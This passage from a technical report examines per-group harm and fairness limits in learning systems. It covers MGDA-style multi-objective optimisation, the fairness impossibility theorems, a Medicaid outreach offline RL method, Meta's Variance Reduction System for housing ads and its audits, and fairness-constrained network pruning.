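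One family of methods looks for such shared directions. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes the gradients of several losses $L_i$ and finds non-negative weights $c_i$, summing to 1, that make the weighted sum $\sum_i c_i \nabla L_i$ as short as possible. If this sum isn't zero, a small step against it reduces every loss. If it is zero, no direction improves all the objectives at once. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call such a policy Pareto stationary in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*.

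MGDA cannot resolve a real conflict between the limits. With the ring road closed, the two harm gradients cancel exactly under every policy, so the algorithm would stop where it started and leave the division of harm unchanged.

MGDA also favours losses with small gradients, which may include losses that training has already brought close to their minimum. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, therefore choose the weights that minimise

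$$\Big\|\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\nabla L_i}{L_i}\Big\|$$

and apply them to the original gradients. An objective with a high loss and a shallow gradient, which probably still has far to go, gets more weight. Because the weights come from one set of gradients and the update uses another, however, the update need not improve every objective. In the closed-road example, starting from harms of (2, 6), it would raise group 1's harm to reduce group 2's until both reached 4.

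The test problem has two losses with the same optimum, so there is no real conflict, but one loss is much steeper than the other. MGDA-Decoupled came within 0.01 of the optimum in 265 steps. A version of MGDA that scales all gradients to equal length took 319 steps, group DRO 823 and equal fixed weights 1,201. Standard MGDA got stuck, giving almost all the weight to the loss it had already minimised.

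The gains on language models were small. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained two models on instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the best answers in the dataset. For Gemma-2-2B, MGDA-Decoupled raised the win rate minus the loss rate by 2.3 percentage points over the starting model, the only significant overall gain among the methods. For a smaller Qwen model, the gain was 4.7 points, compared with 4.1 for the version with equal-length gradients.

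Vári-Kakas and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts may have been rare because some of the qualities overlap and all the comparisons came from the same answers. The objectives also did not represent harms to groups, and none had a limit. The test problem shows that a better choice of direction can resolve a training conflict, but the language-model results give little evidence of how often per-group limits cause one.

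Without a linear programme, a designer can try to tell the two kinds of conflict apart by training from several starting policies, with no reward, only to reduce the largest excess over any limit. If a run finds a policy that meets every limit, the limits are compatible. They could still be compatible after repeated failure, because all the runs may have missed the same rare action.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

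People sometimes cite two theorems from the study of risk scores as proof that fairness requirements must conflict. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published the first in 2016. They considered three conditions on a score that estimates each person's risk, such as the risk of reoffending:

- The score is calibrated in each group, so that among people with a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent have the outcome.
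- People who have the outcome get the same average score in every group.
- People who do not have it also get the same average score in every group.

No score can satisfy all three conditions unless the groups have equal rates of the outcome or the score predicts perfectly. An approximate version of this result also holds.

Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 result concerns yes-or-no predictions. It follows from the identity

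$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}),$$

where $p$ is the share of a group with the outcome, PPV is the share of flagged people who have it, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Suppose 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another have the outcome. If PPV is 80 per cent and FNR is 20 per cent in both, the false positive rate has to be 20 per cent in the first group and 5 per cent in the second. An imperfect predictor can't equalise all three measures when $p$ differs.

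Both theorems concern equality between groups, whereas a per-group harm limit only sets an upper bound. In the same example, limits of 20 per cent on each kind of error can be met for both groups, even though one group's false positive rate is four times the other's. The theorems become relevant if a designer also requires equal error rates and calibration.

Absolute limits can still conflict for other reasons. A predictor may be too inaccurate to keep both kinds of error below 5 per cent in any group, and no policy can keep both freight harms at 2 when the ring road closes. Looser limits can remove either conflict, as can better data for the predictor or another road for the freight, even if the groups' underlying rates never become equal.

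## What per-group limits have achieved in applied systems

Very few attempts to limit harm or disparity by group have involved real people. A health company used its patient records to set a separate risk threshold for each group, and Meta used reinforcement learning to control which groups of users saw its housing advertisements. Neither system bounds its policy's expected harm to each group, as a CMDP would. The best evidence on whether limits met in training hold on new data comes from a supervised learning study of compressed image classifiers.

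### Outreach to Medicaid patients

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Teams of nurses and community health workers contact Medicaid patients with complex needs, and decide each week whom to contact, by what means and when to follow up. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, present FG-FARL, a method for recommending these actions. They work for Waymark, the company that supplied the records. The learning is "offline", meaning that the system learns from past records and tries nothing out. It has three steps:

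1. A logistic regression estimates the risk of an adverse event, such as an acute illness, from the patient's current state.
2. The designer sets a risk threshold for each group. Records below the threshold count as safe.
3. A second model learns to choose among nine actions, from a text message to a home visit, using only the safe records.

The threshold can serve either of two aims. In coverage mode, the same share of every group's records counts as safe, here about 90 per cent. In harm mode, each group's threshold $\tau_g$ is as high as possible subject to

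$$\Pr(\text{adverse event} \mid \text{risk} < \tau_g,\ \text{group } g) \;\le\; \bar h + \epsilon,$$

where $\bar h$ is the rate of adverse events among the records that a single threshold for everybody would count as safe, and $\epsilon$ is 2 percentage points.

This bounds the rate of adverse events in old records, which reflect decisions the staff had already made. Despite the resemblance, it is not a per-group harm limit, because it does not bound $J_g(\pi)$, the expected harm under the new policy. The third step only learns to predict what the staff did in each state and doesn't search for better actions, so the new policy should closely resemble the old one.

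The table shows the lowest and highest figures among the groups.

| Groups and mode | Records counted as safe | Adverse events among them |
|---|---|---|
| Race, coverage | 87.5–88.1% | 1.1–1.2% |
| Race, harm | 99.6–99.7% | 1.6–1.8% |
| Sex, coverage | 87.8% | 1.1–1.2% |
| Sex, harm | 99.6–99.7% | 1.7% |

The harm limit seems to have had almost no effect. The limit is at least 2 per cent, since $\epsilon$ alone is 2 points, and every group stayed under 2 per cent with nearly all its records included. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would be lost under a binding limit.

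Coverage mode excluded about an eighth of each group's records, those with the highest predicted risk. Leaving them out lowers the recorded rate of adverse events without making any patient safer. Basu and colleagues suggest that a deployed system could also decline to make recommendations for patients above the threshold. Unless staff handled those cases, the people most in need of a visit might not get one, as in the clinic example.

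Small groups again have weaker guarantees. Basu and colleagues give a group its own threshold only if there are at least 200 records from which to set it. With exactly 200, their theorem guarantees, at 95 per cent confidence, coverage of only about 80 per cent, below the target of 90. For harm mode, they prove only that the threshold approaches the right value as records accumulate.

Basu and colleagues found no measurable loss in performance. With adverse events counted as negative reward, the policy's estimated value was −0.157, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.171 to −0.144. A rival method that reweights the groups scored almost the same. In a simpler estimate, the values of FG-FARL, of a version with one threshold for everyone, and of plain imitation of the staff were all within 0.00001 of one another. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. Adverse events are rare,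 the estimates use few patient characteristics, and the policies mostly agree with past practice, so similar scores were likely whether or not the thresholds mattered.

The differences between groups were much larger. The estimated value was −0.127 for white patients and −0.199 for Hispanic patients, under both FG-FARL and the reweighting method. All these figures come from past records, and the paper reports no trial in which patients received the recommended care, so nobody knows yet whether the method would reduce harm.

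### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta deployed its system to real users after the US government sued it in June 2022, alleging that its algorithms discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics in deciding who saw housing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Under the settlement, described in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta had to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements, and build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). Austin (2023) reports in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta launched VRS for American housing advertisements in January 2023 and extended it to employment and credit advertisements in October.

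VRS compares who sees an advertisement with who could have seen it. An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one user. Let $q_g$ be group $g$'s share of the advertisement's impressions. Let $e_g$ be its share of all the advertising impressions that users who fit the advertiser's criteria received over the previous 30 days. The "variance" in the system's name is not the statistical quantity but the gap

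$$\frac12 \sum_g |q_g - e_g|.$$

If men and women each make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience, but men receive 40 per cent of impressions and women 60 per cent, the gap for each group is 10 percentage points. A limit on this gap is a parity constraint on delivery. It doesn't limit how many people miss a housing offer, much as parity in the freight example allows harms of (4, 4).

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe the controller in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. Advertisements compete in an auction each time Meta has space to show one to a user. For a housing advertisement, the controller receives a numerical summary of the user and the direction of the current gap for each group, but not the user's race or gender. It then either raises the advertisement's bid or leaves it alone, and an alternative version can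 lower the bid. The system measures the gap again after a set number of impressions.

In training, the controller's reward rises by 1 for each impression that goes to a group whose share is too small and falls by 1 for each that goes to a group whose share is too large. If men's share is too small, a batch with 70 impressions for men and 30 for women gives a reward of 40. Meta trains separate controllers for gender and race on past data and combines them by fixed rules. The policy stays fixed in use, but its behaviour depends on the measured gap. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a similar method, in which the policy responds to multipliers instead of the gap.

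Meta takes gender from users' profiles but does not store race. It estimates race from surname and postcode using census statistics, assigns users to groups using a 50 per cent probability threshold, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. The race targets therefore apply to estimated groups and have the usual problems of proxy labels.

### Whether Meta met its targets

The agreement does not limit the gap for every advertisement. It sets a minimum share of advertisements whose gap must be at most 10 per cent, and another for 5 per cent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the work of a consultancy that reviews Meta's compliance, gives these results for May to August 2024:

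| Gap | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. Its margins had been thinner in late 2023, when Guidehouse reported 81.3 and 58.8 per cent for estimated race against targets of 80.1 and 56.8.

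Many advertisements still had large gaps even though the targets were met. Among those with at least 300 impressions, 16 per cent had a gap by estimated race above 10 per cent, and 36 per cent had one above 5 per cent. Chance explains part of this. If each of 300 impressions were equally likely to go to a man or a woman, the gap would exceed 5 per cent about 7 per cent of the time. With 1,000 impressions, this would happen well under 1 per cent of the time, which helps to explain why the targets are stricter for advertisements with more impressions.

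The review has limited independence. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. Using artificial data, it also found that the results depend on the probability threshold for estimating race, though it considered Meta's choice reasonable. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that Meta pays the reviewer, and that the reviewer cannot inspect the company's internal data, runs no test advertisements and receives no information about costs.

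### Who paid for smaller gaps

Imana and colleagues also argue that Meta could meet the targets without giving anyone better access to housing. Suppose an advertisement has 400 impressions among men and 600 among women, and men and women each make up half of the eligible audience. Meta could close the gap by cutting the women's impressions to 400, without showing the advertisement to any more men. It could also show the advertisement 200 more times to men who have already seen it. The targets also give every advertisement equal weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million, so Meta could meet them by concentrating on small advertisers.

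Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical advertising campaigns, one with VRS and one without. VRS reduced the gap but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people and some users lost the chance to see an offer. The researchers then tried splitting an advertiser's budget instead, which reached more people in every group than VRS did and cost advertisers less. At least part of the extra cost of VRS therefore came from Meta's design and not from the settlement's requirement to reduce gaps. The compliance reports could not have revealed this, because they measure shares of impressions and not the number of people reached.

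The Justice Department said court oversight would run through 27 June 2026. Its case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the last dated October 2024 and revised that December. In July 2026, the latest update on Austin's page was from December 2023. It is therefore unclear whether Meta still runs VRS, or whether the gaps have widened since oversight ended. Meta extended the system to employment and credit voluntarily, so it may have reasons to keep it. But with federal policy now opposed to disparate-impact liability, the government seems unlikely to demand new targets.

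### Limits that hold in training but not on new data

Developers often shrink a neural network by removing most of its connections, called pruning, so that it can run on a phone. Average accuracy may barely change while accuracy for a small group falls sharply. Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, used multipliers to prevent this. For each group, they required

$$(\text{accuracy lost by group } g) - (\text{accuracy lost overall}) \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

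The limit is relative to the average, so a group can lose a lot of accuracy if the other groups do too. Accuracy has no useful gradient, because a small change in the network usually changes no answers. Hashemizadeh and colleagues therefore trained the network on a smooth substitute for accuracy and updated the multipliers with the real accuracy. Since a training batch may contain few members of a small group, they estimated each group's accuracy from its most recent examples across several batches.

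The table shows the largest excess loss for any group, in percentage points. "Ordinary" means further training without limits after pruning. FairFace and UTKFace contain photographs of faces. CIFAR-100 contains pictures of objects, and each of its 100 classes counts as a group.

| Dataset, groups and share pruned | Limit | Training data, ordinary | Training data, limits | New data, ordinary | New data, limits |
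|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, race, 99% | 2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| UTKFace, race and gender, 90% | 3 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| UTKFace, race and gender, 92.5% | 3 | 30.7 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, class, 92.5% | 2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

The method met every limit on the training data, even when there were 100 at once. On new data, the average result met the limit in two rows and exceeded it in the other two, by a factor of nearly seven on CIFAR-100. In every row, the improvement on new data over ordinary training was smaller than the variation between runs. Hashemizadeh and colleagues conclude that all the methods they tested, including their own, fail to prevent unequal losses on new data.

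Some of the failure on CIFAR-100 may be a measurement problem, because the dataset has only 100 test pictures per class. If pruning affected every class equally, and the full and pruned networks differed on a fifth of pictures in whether they answered correctly, chance alone would give the worst of the 100 classes an excess loss of about 11 points. A test this small cannot establish whether a limit of 2 holds for each class. The training data had a different weakness, since the network classified 99.6 per cent of them correctly, which left little room for any class to do badly. The same problem undermined group DRO on Sagawa and colleagues' datasets.

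The limits had little effect on average accuracy. On UTKFace they reduced accuracy on the training data by just under 2 percentage points, but accuracy on new data was between 0.1 points lower and 0.6 points higher than with ordinary training across the four rows. A stronger comparison is with the ordinary network saved when its average accuracy on test data was highest. With 90 per cent of connections pruned on UTKFace, average accuracy was 80.2 per cent with the limits and 81.0 per cent for the ordinary network, but the worst-affected group's excess loss was 2.3 points with the limits and 6.9 points for the ordinary network.

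### Commercial language models

Published experiments on language models have mostly used pooled limits, parity constraints or worst-group objectives instead of per-group harm limits. They don't show how large developers train their commercial models.

Outsiders would need more than a low average rate of harmful answers to check a developer's claim that it used per-group limits. They would need to know the groups, the harm signal and limit for each, the results on prompts not used in training, and how often the model refused harmless requests from each group.
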